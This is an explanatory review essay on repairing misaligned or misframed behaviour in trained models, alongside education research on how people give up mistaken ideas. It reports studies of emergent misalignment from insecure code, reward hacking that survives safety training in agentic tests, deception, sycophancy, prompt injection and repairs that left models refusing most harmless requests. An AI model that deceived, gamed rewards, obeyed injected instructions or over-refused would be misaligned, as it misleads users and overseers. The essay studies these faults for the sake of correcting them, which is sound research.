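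This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Soligo and colleagues that models trained on bad medical advice became broadly misaligned even when five sixths of the data was good advice on other subjects. Code and chat look very different, so a model can easily learn that the bad behaviour belongs to one of them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. So a model can sometimes easily learn to behave badly only in contexts related to fish, and the third premise seems to depend heavily on the data and the model.

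The researchers also tried correcting the fault afterwards, which is closer to what a developer would do. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.41 per cent under the code-like prompt.

The later training mostly worked. Models trained on the 90 per cent mix had given misaligned answers a quarter of the time under the same prompt, so the later training probably removed about 98 per cent of those answers. It used ordinary chat, so most of the improvement carried over to prompts unlike the corrections, which counts against the second premise. Later training may have worked better than mixing because no insecure code remained in the data to reinforce the bad behaviour.

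The repair was still incomplete. The rate of 0.41 per cent is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three trained copies of the model), but GPT-4o without any of this training gave no such answers. The rate was also ten times higher than on the standard questions, so testing on those alone would have understated what remained. Results with other chat data were consistent.

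Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more worrying case from 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that had learned to cheat for reward. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. The training pipeline was realistic, whereas the experiments with insecure code were small and artificial, so the 0.41 per cent figure shouldn't be taken as typical.

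### How about 120 examples restored a model

OpenAI researchers had earlier reported a much quicker repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of retraining, or about 120 examples, only 0.1 per cent of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Retraining on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned.

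"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compares GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training that made it misaligned. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that had become more active, then artificially strengthened each one to see its effect. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in an ordinary model made the model answer like a comic villain, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

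If many bad answers share a source, training in one area can weaken that source and improve all of them. Coherence, the first premise, can therefore make correction easier. Training on health advice, an unrelated subject, removed nearly all of the harmful answers that training on insecure code had produced.

Unlike the CoinRun agents, GPT-4o had behaved well before someone trained it on 6,000 bad examples, so the repair only had to bring back behaviour it had already learned thoroughly. An agent that has only learned to run right has no earlier good behaviour to return to. Wang and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

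The repair was also less complete than it appears from the main score. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature didn't return to its original level. On a wider set of tests, all the bad behaviours declined, but some took much longer than 35 steps and a few hadn't fully recovered after 180. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject reverse the bad training more fully, while those from another subject mainly stop it from spreading. The 44 questions also didn't include the code-like instruction that Dubiński and colleagues later used, so the two studies don't really conflict.

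Later work supports the idea of a shared source but suggests it isn't the only one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and could bring misaligned models back to near their original behaviour by adjusting single features. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed a persona direction from a model's internal activity throughout its training on bad data. Misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent in one setting and from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent in another, so a good part of it didn't depend on that direction.

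One intervention, steering a model away from the persona during training, raised misalignment from about 24 to 51 per cent. Perhaps training pushed the model further towards the persona to overcome the steering, and that extra shift remained afterwards. The result comes from a single training run per condition in one set-up, so it may not generalise.

### Repairs that reached untrained tests

The researchers in these studies had created the fault themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that small open models already had, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose, test and improve training methods for up to 48 hours per fault.

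For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each benchmark. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. They also kept one benchmark per fault hidden from the agents.

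For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on larger models, and nearly always in open-ended conversations where another AI model generated new ways to provoke the fault. This is strong evidence that corrective training can improve behavior in cases it didn't include.

The results depended heavily on what the agents trained against. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap and widened it by 11.9 per cent. Three teams that each worked on a single benchmark for jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) made similar progress on it but almost none, on average, on benchmarks they hadn't seen. Some of their methods simply taught the model to refuse more, and one left it answering only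 6 per cent of harmless requests. The researchers' checks rejected such methods.

The winning method against deception shows how a correction can target the rule behind the errors. The small model Gemma 2 2B tended to accept false statements in its prompt even when it had learned the correct facts. Training it to ignore added text would fix that, but the model might then also ignore legitimate instructions. The agents instead wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one. Because the prompts differed only in whether the statement was true, the model could not succeed by following a rule about the wording. The method closed 82 per cent of the gap.

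Training on good answers was sometimes not enough. For sycophancy, the agents' best method closed 26.4 per cent of the gap. With supervised fine-tuning alone, they closed at most 6.0 per cent, however they chose the examples. When they could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7 per cent. The researchers ran each version only once, on one model, but the differences are large.

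Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks that were new but in which the same mechanism seemed to produce the fault, because a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies on instruction may need different repairs. Their results therefore show that a repair can carry over to new tests of the same kind of failure, but they don't show that fixing one kind of lying makes a model honest. Some faults remained severe. In the open-ended conversations, scored from 1 to 10 with higher scores worse, prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1 but deception only from 7.5 to 5.7. All ten repaired models also scored somewhat lower on following detailed instructions, though each drop was within the margin of error.

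### Correcting a fact without its consequences

Changing one fact in a language model is about as local as a correction can be. It also has consequences that researchers can check, since a model that has taken in the new fact should change its answers to other questions that depend on it. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives the example of changing a model's answer about who Alice's father is. The model goes on naming the old father's wife as her mother. (That could be true in some families, but it isn't what the model would normally infer.)

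*SUIT* (2025) reports tests of three editing methods on 100 such changes. Two of the methods always gave the new answer when a question used another name for the same person, but all three got only 19 to 26 per cent of the logical consequences right. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that can name a country's new prime minister but can't say which party that person leads.

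In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested whether models can reason with facts they learn through fine-tuning. For example, a model that had learned that someone is now a citizen of Japan was asked for the head of state of that person's country, which requires two steps. After fine-tuning, three models could state 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts but answered only about 30 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. When the questions used facts the models already knew, they answered a little over half correctly. Training on additional reasoning examples written by another model made almost no difference.

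The failure came from the information the models reasoned with, rather than from their reasoning. The second step reads the country from the network's middle layers, where the activity for the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" usually still resembled the old country's more than Japan's. Fine-tuning had mainly changed the layers near the output, which determine the model's wording. When Shi replaced the activity for that phrase with the activity normally produced by the word "Japan", accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 54 per cent in one model. The model had learned to give the new answer while the old one still shaped its other answers, as happened with the children who pictured a hollow earth.

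Shi added a term to the training loss that makes the phrase produce the same internal activity as the new country's name. This raised the models' accuracy on two-step questions to between 62 and 71 per cent, without training them on any such questions. That was higher than their accuracy on two-step questions about facts they already knew.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed answers it should have left alone. Shi tested one model on facts of the same type about other people, such as their citizenship, which it had previously got right. After a single correction, the model still got only 42 per cent of them right, compared with 66 per cent using Shi's method. The same edit can therefore fail to change what follows from a fact and still disrupt similar facts about other people.

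Varied training material can make a model apply a new fact much more widely. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared direct edits to the network with training on 40,000 invented documents per fact, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then gave the model tasks that never mentioned the fact, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance.

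The direct edits rarely affected these tasks, but the model trained on documents often used the new temperature and usually defended the false fact in arguments. A major reason was the variety of the documents, since training on rewordings of the same description carried over less to other tasks. The method worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use that law to solve physics problems, but could still point out the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

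A false fact differs from a misframed objective, and a model may learn new information about cakes more readily than a new idea of its task. Still, the experiments show that giving the corrected answer, acting on it and defending it don't always occur together, so a developer has to test each one separately.

### What a test of a repair has to include

The most informative test cases are ones the developer didn't train on, where the old framing and the intended task lead to different answers. A picture with a box in the wrong place is one example. Testing more pictures without boxes would measure the model's performance on those pictures more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned the intended task.

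Some test cases should resemble the material that caused the fault. A developer who knows that insecure code caused it can ask ordinary questions in a code-like format. Often nobody knows the cause, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that developers could guess the right cues or search through all of them. Testing the model in several formats, especially as an agent if the corrections were chats, would at least catch failures like the one at Anthropic.

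Rare faults also take many samples to detect. If a model misbehaves in 0.41 per cent of answers, a tester who collects 100 answers has a 66 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 800 answers, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if n independent answers contain no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 answers. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of question in the test. In the repaired GPT-4o, two of the eight questions accounted for most of the misbehaviour, and a tester who left those two out would have found little of it, however many answers they collected.

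A test should also include cases where the correction shouldn't change the model's answer. Without them, a model that refuses every request looks safe, and an edit meant to change one person's citizenship looks precise even if it also changes the model's answers about other people's. The tester should compare the repaired model with both the faulty model and one that never had the fault, since a strange prompt may produce strange answers from any model.

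Developers shouldn't choose a repair method with the same test they use for its final evaluation. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmarks to choose which leading methods to examine further, so they treat the open-ended conversations, which played no part in that choice, as the final test.

Internal measurements sometimes reveal a fault before behaviour does. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the model still passed every behavioural test. A normal reading is less informative, because Drake and Eberstadt found that much of the misalignment could survive after they removed the persona direction.

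Finally, the tester should train the repaired model on something else and test it again. Soligo and colleagues suppressed general misalignment with a penalty during training, but the misalignment came back when they continued training without the penalty. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model in commercial use may well go through.

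## What makes people give up a mistaken framework

Corrective training can leave a model's old behaviour in place, so it returns when conditions change. Teachers have a similar problem with pupils, and education researchers have spent more than forty years testing ways to solve it. Several of their methods work, but the average effects are modest, and even experts seem to keep some of the intuitions they had before they studied science.

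### Four conditions for changing a central idea

Posner, Strike and colleagues gave the best-known account of how people replace a central idea in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982). They took it largely from the philosophy of science, and proposed four conditions that usually have to hold before someone makes such a change.

1. The person is dissatisfied with the old idea, usually because it has left them with a collection of problems they can't solve.
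2. The new idea is intelligible, so the person can work out what would follow if it were true.
3. The new idea is plausible. It seems able to solve those problems, and it fits with other things the person knows.
4. The new idea is fruitful, which means that it opens up new questions or applies in new areas.

Telling pupils that an answer is wrong helps only with the first condition. It may make them dissatisfied, but it doesn't give them another idea to adopt. Even a correct alternative can fail the third condition. Before the twentieth century, for example, physicists doubted geologists' claims about the age of the earth because they knew of nothing that could have kept the sun burning for so long.

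Posner and colleagues illustrated the conditions by interviewing physics students and instructors about Einstein's special theory of relativity. The theory assumes that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving steadily relative to one another, and that light in a vacuum always travels at the same speed, however fast its source or the observer is moving. Each assumption is fairly easy to imagine by itself. Accepting both means giving up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone, but a student can use the theory's formulas without doing that.

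One student read an explanation of how two people had synchronised their clocks and repeated it without hesitation, but didn't compare it with the solution she had just attempted. A physics instructor who read the same passage remembered less of it, because he was searching it for anything that would help him sort out his own ideas. Two readers are too few to prove much, but the contrast shows how someone can repeat a correction accurately without using it.

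### Motivation and usefulness

Posner and colleagues treated learning as a rational activity in which students judge ideas by the evidence. They accepted that motivation affects learning but left it out of their account. Pintrich, Marx and Boyle (1993), in *Beyond Cold Conceptual Change*, criticised this as a "cold, or overly rational" model. They argued that a classroom doesn't generally work like a scientific community, and that a student may notice a contradiction and decide it isn't worth the effort to resolve. They suggested that whether students change their ideas also depends on their goals, how much they value the subject, how confident they are in their ability, and whether they think they control the results of their work. There was almost no research on motivation and conceptual change at the time, so this was an argument about what researchers should study.

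Later evidence gives it some support. In *On Warm Conceptual Change*, students read either a traditional textbook passage about light or one that directly challenged common misconceptions. Scores were highest, both immediately and later, among students who read the second passage, were very interested in the topic and had more advanced beliefs about scientific knowledge. But interested students may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that making a student more interested would raise their score.

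*Beyond Evidence-Based Belief Formation* makes a more radical criticism, proposing that people treat concepts as tools and change them when another is more useful, whatever the strength of the evidence. Someone who thinks that moving things naturally stop can push furniture around all their life without that belief causing difficulty. If this view is right, the fourth condition matters more than the first, and teachers should spend less time proving pupils wrong and more giving them problems that only the new idea can solve.

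### Showing people that they are wrong

Showing people evidence against a belief is the most direct way to make them dissatisfied with it, but they may explain the evidence away. Chinn and Brewer describe a teacher who dropped two blocks of different weights in front of pupils who believed that heavy things fall faster. The blocks seemed to land together. Two pupils decided the difference had been too small to see over such a short drop, and others decided the blocks must weigh the same. In a university chemistry laboratory, students produced correct measurements that contradicted their beliefs, and 45 per cent said the measurements were wrong. About half of those had no specific explanation of what had gone wrong.

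According to Research Outreach, Patrice Potvin's review similarly found that contradicting students' ideas achieves little on its own, and works much better when lessons also include activities that help students make sense of the contradiction. Potvin considers his most important finding to be that students need an alternative, or "plan B", from the start. They may already know the scientific idea but not prefer it.

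People don't always give up a mistaken framework when they learn of an alternative. In Chinn and Brewer's dinosaur experiment, reading about a rival theory did not make students more willing to give up their first one.

### Refutation texts

A refutation text supplies the contradiction and the alternative together. It states a common misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains the correct idea. A text about the seasons might read as follows:

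Summer comes to the half of the earth that leans towards the sun, because that half gets more direct sunlight and longer days. Many people think summer is warm because the earth is closer to the sun, but the earth is farthest from the sun in early July, during the northern summer.

An ordinary textbook would probably give only the last sentence. A pupil could accept it and go on believing that distance matters too.

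*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Each study compared a refutation text with a text on the same subject that didn't refute anything, so the results measure the benefit of the refutation itself. On tests of accurate beliefs after reading, refutation texts had an average advantage of 0.37 standard deviations, so a typical reader of a refutation text scored higher than about 64 per cent of the readers of the other texts. The advantage was 0.36 standard deviations when the researchers compared changes in scores from before to after reading.

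This advantage varied a lot between studies, although the researchers call it consistent. They estimate that 95 per cent of true effects in comparable new studies would fall between −0.53 and 1.26, so a particular text could help a lot, do nothing or make things worse. None of the 26 possible explanations they tested, including the topic, the style of the text and the delay before the test, accounted for the variation. Most of the studies used university students. Only three measured changes in accuracy among primary-school children, and their average effect of 0.21 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

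Some psychologists have worried that repeating a misconception, even to reject it, could make people believe it more. Danielson and colleagues found no sign that this happens widely. Panayiota Kendeou and her colleagues have suggested that repeating it may help because people don't erase what they have learned, so the old idea competes with the new one. They suggest that reading both close together lets a person compare them and notice the conflict, and makes the new idea more likely to come to mind later. Danielson and colleagues think their results fit this explanation best, because the effect didn't seem to depend on the readers or the subject. This is weak support, since many of their comparisons included too few studies to detect a difference.

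Correcting a misconception may leave the framework behind it unchanged. Danielson and colleagues give the example of someone who learns that COVID-19 vaccines don't cause infertility. This may be an isolated fact that doesn't change how the person understands viruses and fertility. But someone who learns how greenhouse gases trap heat may understand global warming differently, because many of their other beliefs depend on that mechanism. The same kind of text can therefore correct a single belief or change the framework, depending on how many other beliefs rely on the one it refutes.

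Research on misinformation also shows that a correction can work without removing the original belief's influence. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations), but the misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 afterward. It persisted more strongly when people had come up with their own reasons to believe it. This may make frameworks harder to correct, since people use them to explain things all the time.

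### Bridging analogies and category training

Posner and colleagues thought that analogies could make a new idea intelligible. A bridging analogy does this in stages, starting from a case where the learner's intuition is already right. For example, many students don't believe a table pushes up on a book lying on it. The teacher starts with a hand pressing down on a spring, which students readily agree pushes back. The teacher then moves to a book on a soft foam cushion, and then to a book on a thin board that bends a little. A student who accepts each step can come to see the table as a very stiff spring.

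Brown and Clement's lesson on "springiness" used this approach. Like local correction, it works through single cases, but the teacher chooses them so that each is only slightly harder to accept than the last. Going straight from the spring to the table would probably fail, because students would see no similarity between them.

Category training starts before pupils have met the topic. It is based on Michelene Chi's theory that many misconceptions come from putting something in the wrong basic category. A teacher who wants to explain diffusion could first teach pupils about processes that have no single cause, using a familiar case such as a traffic jam. Every car in the jam moves forwards or stands still, but the jam can move backwards along the road without any driver directing it. When pupils later learn how dye spreads through water, they already have a suitable category for it and don't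 need to look for something pushing the dye.

Danielson and colleagues point out that a fish's tail fin is vertical and a whale's is horizontal. Learning this corrects one fact, but a pupil who reclassifies whales as mammals can work out that they breathe air and feed their young on milk, without separate lessons on either. If Chi is right, training in the category of processes without a single cause should likewise improve pupils' answers about diffusion, heat and natural selection together. If pupils' mistakes about these topics are unrelated, the training should help with one at most. There is far less evidence for category training or bridging analogies than for refutation texts.

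### Interactive physics courses

In 1985, Halloun and Hestenes reported tests of physics students at Arizona State University, who were taught by four professors with very different styles. The courses changed the students' everyday beliefs about motion only slightly, and students learned about the same amount whichever professor they had.

In *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, Hake (1998) examined whether other kinds of teaching did better, using results from 62 introductory courses at schools, colleges and universities, with 6,542 students. Students took a multiple-choice test of basic ideas about force and motion before and after the course. Researchers had based the wrong options on interviews with students, so these options match common misconceptions. A student who consistently follows those misconceptions can score below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

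Classes started at different levels, so Hake compared their normalised gains:

normalised gain = (final average − initial average) / (100 − initial average)

A class that improves from 40 to 55 per cent has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, which is a normalised gain of 0.25. Hake called a course interactive if it made substantial use of activities that gave students immediate feedback through discussion with each other or their teachers. Traditional courses relied on lectures, laboratory exercises with set instructions and exams with standard calculations.

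| Teaching | Courses | Students | Average normalised gain | Courses with a gain of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 14 | 2,084 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Interactive | 48 | 4,458 | 0.48 | 41 |

The interactive courses gained about twice as much but still averaged less than half of the possible improvement, and none reached 70% of it. A separate problem-solving test, available for 30 of the courses, gave very similar rankings, so the interactive courses don't seem to have taught concepts at the expense of calculation.

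Hake's comparison can't establish how much of the difference came from the teaching. Students and teachers weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of course. He asked physics teachers to send him their results, and acknowledges that this favoured outstanding courses. Teachers who try new methods may also be more enthusiastic, or give more time to the ideas on the test. The students themselves can also make a large difference. At one college, an evening class had a gain of 0.64 and a day class 0.47, with the same materials and methods. The teacher thought this was because the evening students were older and more dedicated. The difference of 0.17 is about two thirds of the gap between interactive and traditional courses, though chance may have contributed, since classes at the colleges were small.

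Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues (2016), in *Secondary analysis of teaching methods in introductory physics*, found the same advantage in published results from about 600 college and university classes, with some 45,000 students. Class size, type of institution and students' initial scores didn't explain it. But teachers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

Studies that compare interactive and lecture-based classes using the same or equivalent exams provide better-controlled evidence. Freeman and colleagues (2014) combined such studies across science, engineering and mathematics and found that active learning raised scores by an average of 0.47 standard deviations. Students in lecture courses were 1.5 times as likely to fail as those in active-learning courses. An update, *Active Learning's Impact on Student Course Performance in STEM Varies by Type and Intensity*, found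 an average effect of 0.52 in 134 studies published between 2010 and 2017.

"Active learning" covers many different activities. *Use of a specific set of learner-centered evidence-based teaching practices* notes that the studies behind the best-known meta-analyses often described their methods only briefly, so it is hard to know which activities helped. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures* looked at a single, well-defined method and found a smaller improvement of 0.29, but the effect on failure was almost the same as in the broader analysis. With this method, 22 per cent of students failed, compared with 36 per cent in lecture courses.

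Ordinary exams test much more than misconceptions, so higher marks don't prove that students changed how they think about a subject. Hake's study measured such changes more directly but lacked proper controls. Together, the results make it likely that interactive teaching changes students' basic ideas more than lectures do, though probably by less than Hake's twofold difference suggests.

### Refining the old idea

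Interactive teaching also gives some support to feedback on one case at a time. In Peer Instruction, a common method in large classes, students think about a conceptual question alone, discuss it and vote on the answer. The teacher can see at once what the class has misunderstood and respond. This feedback comes with explanations from the teacher or other students, though, unlike a mark on an exercise.

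In 1993, Smith, diSessa and Roschelle made the theoretical case for building on misconceptions. According to Vosniadou's *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science*, they objected to teaching by confrontation because people can build new knowledge only from what they already know. They saw intuitive ideas as resources that students can refine and combine into scientific ones. diSessa (2002) describes an expert's concept as drawing on many pieces of naive knowledge that the learner has gradually changed, added to and reorganised.

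For example, the intuition that more effort gets more result, and more resistance gets less, can mislead students about motion. But it is almost exactly right for a simple electrical circuit, where doubling the voltage doubles the current and doubling the resistance halves it. A teacher who persuaded students to abandon the intuition would deprive them of something they need.

Well-chosen cases can also improve an intuition that causes mistakes. Suppose a pupil believes that moving things naturally stop. A teacher could have the pupil slide the same object across carpet, then a polished table, then ice. The object goes further each time, and the pupil may conclude that things stop because something slows them down. The object still stopped every time, so the trials didn't contradict the original belief, but the pupil can now explain why it stopped and predict what would happen if nothing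 slowed it down. Fifty trials on different carpets would have given the pupil much less reason to think about the surface.

Vosniadou objects that this approach doesn't tell teachers what to do about intuitions that aren't useful for learning a scientific theory. A child who thinks people would fall off the underside of the earth can't get to the right answer just by refining the everyday meaning of "down". Vosniadou would still use contradiction, mainly to make pupils aware of the gap between their ideas and the scientific ones. She also recommends teaching topics in an order that pupils can follow, so that new information is less likely to turn into a misconception.

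Recent work hasn't settled which approach is better. Majidy (2026), in *Addressing misconceptions in university physics*, accepts that misconceptions need not be coherent and that students' existing knowledge can be useful. Majidy collected 43 works on remedying misconceptions, nearly all based on reflection, discussion or experiments, but didn't compare how effective they are.

### Old ideas that survive

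Posner and colleagues wrote about replacing one idea with another, but later experiments suggest that the old idea often remains. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked college-educated adults to judge scientific statements as quickly as they could. Some statements agreed with everyday intuition, such as that the moon goes round the earth, and others conflicted with it, such as that the earth goes round the sun. Vosniadou reports that people were slower and less accurate on the statements that conflicted with intuition.

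If these adults had fully replaced their childhood theories, intuition should no longer have slowed them down. But they may have been slower just because they knew the counter-intuitive facts less well. That explanation works less well for the professional scientists who endorsed purpose-based explanations of nature when rushed, since they presumably knew the subject thoroughly.

In 2014, Steve Masson and colleagues scanned the brains of experts and novices as they judged whether simple electrical circuits were correct. When the circuits were incorrect, the experts showed more activity than the novices in brain areas involved in inhibition, the ability to hold back a response. If training had removed the experts' misconceptions, they should have had less to hold back than the novices. But those brain areas do other things too, and the experts may simply have been better at noticing that something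 was wrong.

An ordinary test may not show whether a student has replaced an old idea or only learned to suppress it. Suppose the old idea comes to mind in half a second and the scientific one in a second and a half. A student with a minute to answer can reject the old idea and get every question right, but with only one second the same student will give the old answer every time. A student who had replaced the old idea might also make more mistakes when rushed, but those mistakes wouldn't keep matching the old idea.

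Suppression also depends on recognising when it is needed. A student may reliably suppress a mistaken intuition in a physics exam, where the setting reminds them to think scientifically, but forget to when judging how far to stand from a moving car. This resembles conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well on standard tests but badly when a prompt looks like its old training data, although the causes may be quite different.

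Vosniadou suggests that the old and new ideas belong to separate belief systems, which use overlapping but partly distinct brain networks. On this view, the two systems contradict each other, but people appear consistent because they are good at choosing the right one for the task. Studies have linked pupils' ability to inhibit responses with how well they learn counter-intuitive ideas in science and mathematics. Vosniadou recommends that science teachers help pupils develop this ability, although the link doesn't establish that training it would improve their learning.

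If old ideas usually survive, a teacher can give pupils practice at spotting when intuition misleads them, rather than aim to delete those ideas. The teacher can then test the pupils some months later, under time pressure and in a setting that doesn't look like a science lesson.

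## Changing how a trained model reads its task

Reframing changes how the learner interprets the task, not just its individual outputs. Developers can look for cases that expose a wrong goal, give the learner a concept it lacks, change what the training examples imply, or explain the task in the training material. Some of these methods have worked much better than correcting outputs. But one of the most direct, training a model to believe a new account of its task, changed what the model wrote about the task but not what it learned from later training.

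### Searching for the cases that separate goals

A wrong goal can survive because training rarely includes a case that exposes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find such cases automatically, using a quantity called regret:

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 mazes. If the agent always runs to that corner, its regret (the best possible return minus its own) is 0 in those mazes and 1 in the other. That one failure barely lowers the average return, which ordinary training maximises. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary, a second program that picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. The adversary would keep picking the maze where the cheese is elsewhere until the agent learned to find it.

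An adversary that looked only for low scores would work less well. It might pick mazes where a wall cuts off the cheese, and an agent can't learn anything from those. Regret in such a maze is 0, because no agent could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if this kind of training gets within ε of its best possible result, the agent's return will be within ε of the best achievable on any mix of levels from the same game. An agent that lost much of that return by pursuing a wrong goal couldn't meet this standard. However, the proof assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels, and real adversaries don't always find them.

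One of the two adversaries in the experiments sampled ordinary levels and kept the ones with high regret for the agent to practise on. The other also made small changes to those levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, every adversarial version learned the right goal when 1 per cent of the original levels separated the two goals, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. The best version combined the level-editing adversary with exact knowledge of the highest possible score. It worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

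Without that exact knowledge, the results were less reliable. The researchers' practical estimate of regret used the agent's highest score so far on a level instead of the best possible score. This fails when the agent has never done well on that level. If an agent could open three chests but has only opened one, its true regret is two chests but its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary moves on to another level. In the game with keys and chests, training with the level-editing adversary and this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

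The simpler adversary also can't use a level that never appears. The researchers found that the editing method could prevent the wrong goal even when none of the original levels separated the goals, provided its edits could create some that did.

Both methods need a reward that is correct in the unusual cases they find. They can't expose an agent whose goal is the reward itself, because regret is measured in reward and such an agent has no regret. As with the random coins in CoinRun, the researchers trained each agent from scratch, so they showed how to prevent a misframed objective, not how to repair one.

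### Adding a concept the learner lacks

A learner that can't represent the intended goal won't benefit from cases that distinguish it from other goals. The kitchen robots that Bobu and colleagues studied could detect this problem because a person's pushes looked random under every objective on their list, but the robots responded only by learning less from those pushes. The researchers considered giving the robots a longer list from the start or extending the list as data came in. But they objected that even a complex model won't cover everything people care about, and that refitting it to recent data risks overfitting to the accidents of a few examples.

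Bobu later worked with other researchers on a method called feature expansive reward learning, in which the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature. Suppose the robot has no concept of distance from a laptop. The person moves its arm from directly above the laptop to somewhere far away, and does this several times from different directions. The robot trains a small neural network φ to score earlier positions on each path higher than later ones:

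P(s ranks above s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

Here s and s′ are two positions of the arm. Once the network ranks them correctly, the robot adds the network's output to its list of features and uses corrections or demonstrations to learn how much weight to give it. A push that made no sense before can now mean "stay away from the laptop". In tests on a robot arm, objectives learned in these two steps generalised better than those a neural network learned from demonstrations in a single step.

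The method still depends on the robot detecting that a feature is missing, which is harder when a known feature happens to explain the push. The person also has to know which feature matters and be able to demonstrate it. It is easy to show distance from a laptop with an arm, but hard to show how to avoid embarrassing guests.

More recent robots take instructions in words, so a person could name the missing concept instead of tracing it. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a robot that reached for the right object and missed should ask how far to move, while one that misread the task should ask which object to reach for or what plan to follow. The answer may have to come from a person. When they gave the language model GPT-5 mini videos of failed attempts and had it write corrections in the same form as a human's, none rescued an attempt. They point to newer systems that infer what people care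 about from corrections, or that store corrections as reusable skills, but they still consider it an open problem to get a robot to retain and generalise what a correction meant.

### Changing what the examples imply

Sometimes developers have only flawed training data and can't easily produce better. Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed answers but changes the requests so that they ask for the flaw. Two groups developed the idea independently in 2025 and published it under the same name.

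In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took short maths questions and rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from this data and kept them on unrelated questions. The researchers then set out to teach it only the capitals.

1. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example.
2. They fine-tuned the model on the same Spanish answers as before.
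3. They removed the instruction and tested the model on other questions.

The model now answered in English, often in capitals. When the researchers added an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

The likely reason is that training changes a model more when the model gave the training answer a low probability. In the simplest case, a choice between two options, each example pushes the model towards the option shown with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that option. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time by default and 95 per cent when told to. A Spanish example then pushes with a strength of 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Because the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, training with it does little to make the model answer in Spanish in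 general.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first training a small model to speak Spanish whenever it was told "You are Bob". That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. Inoculation worked less well in a similar test with capital letters and the name Alice.

They also used the method against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, on cheating for reward and on unpopular tastes in art. The models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, but the inoculation stopped most of the spread of misbehaviour to other subjects. An instruction that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code had no such effect.

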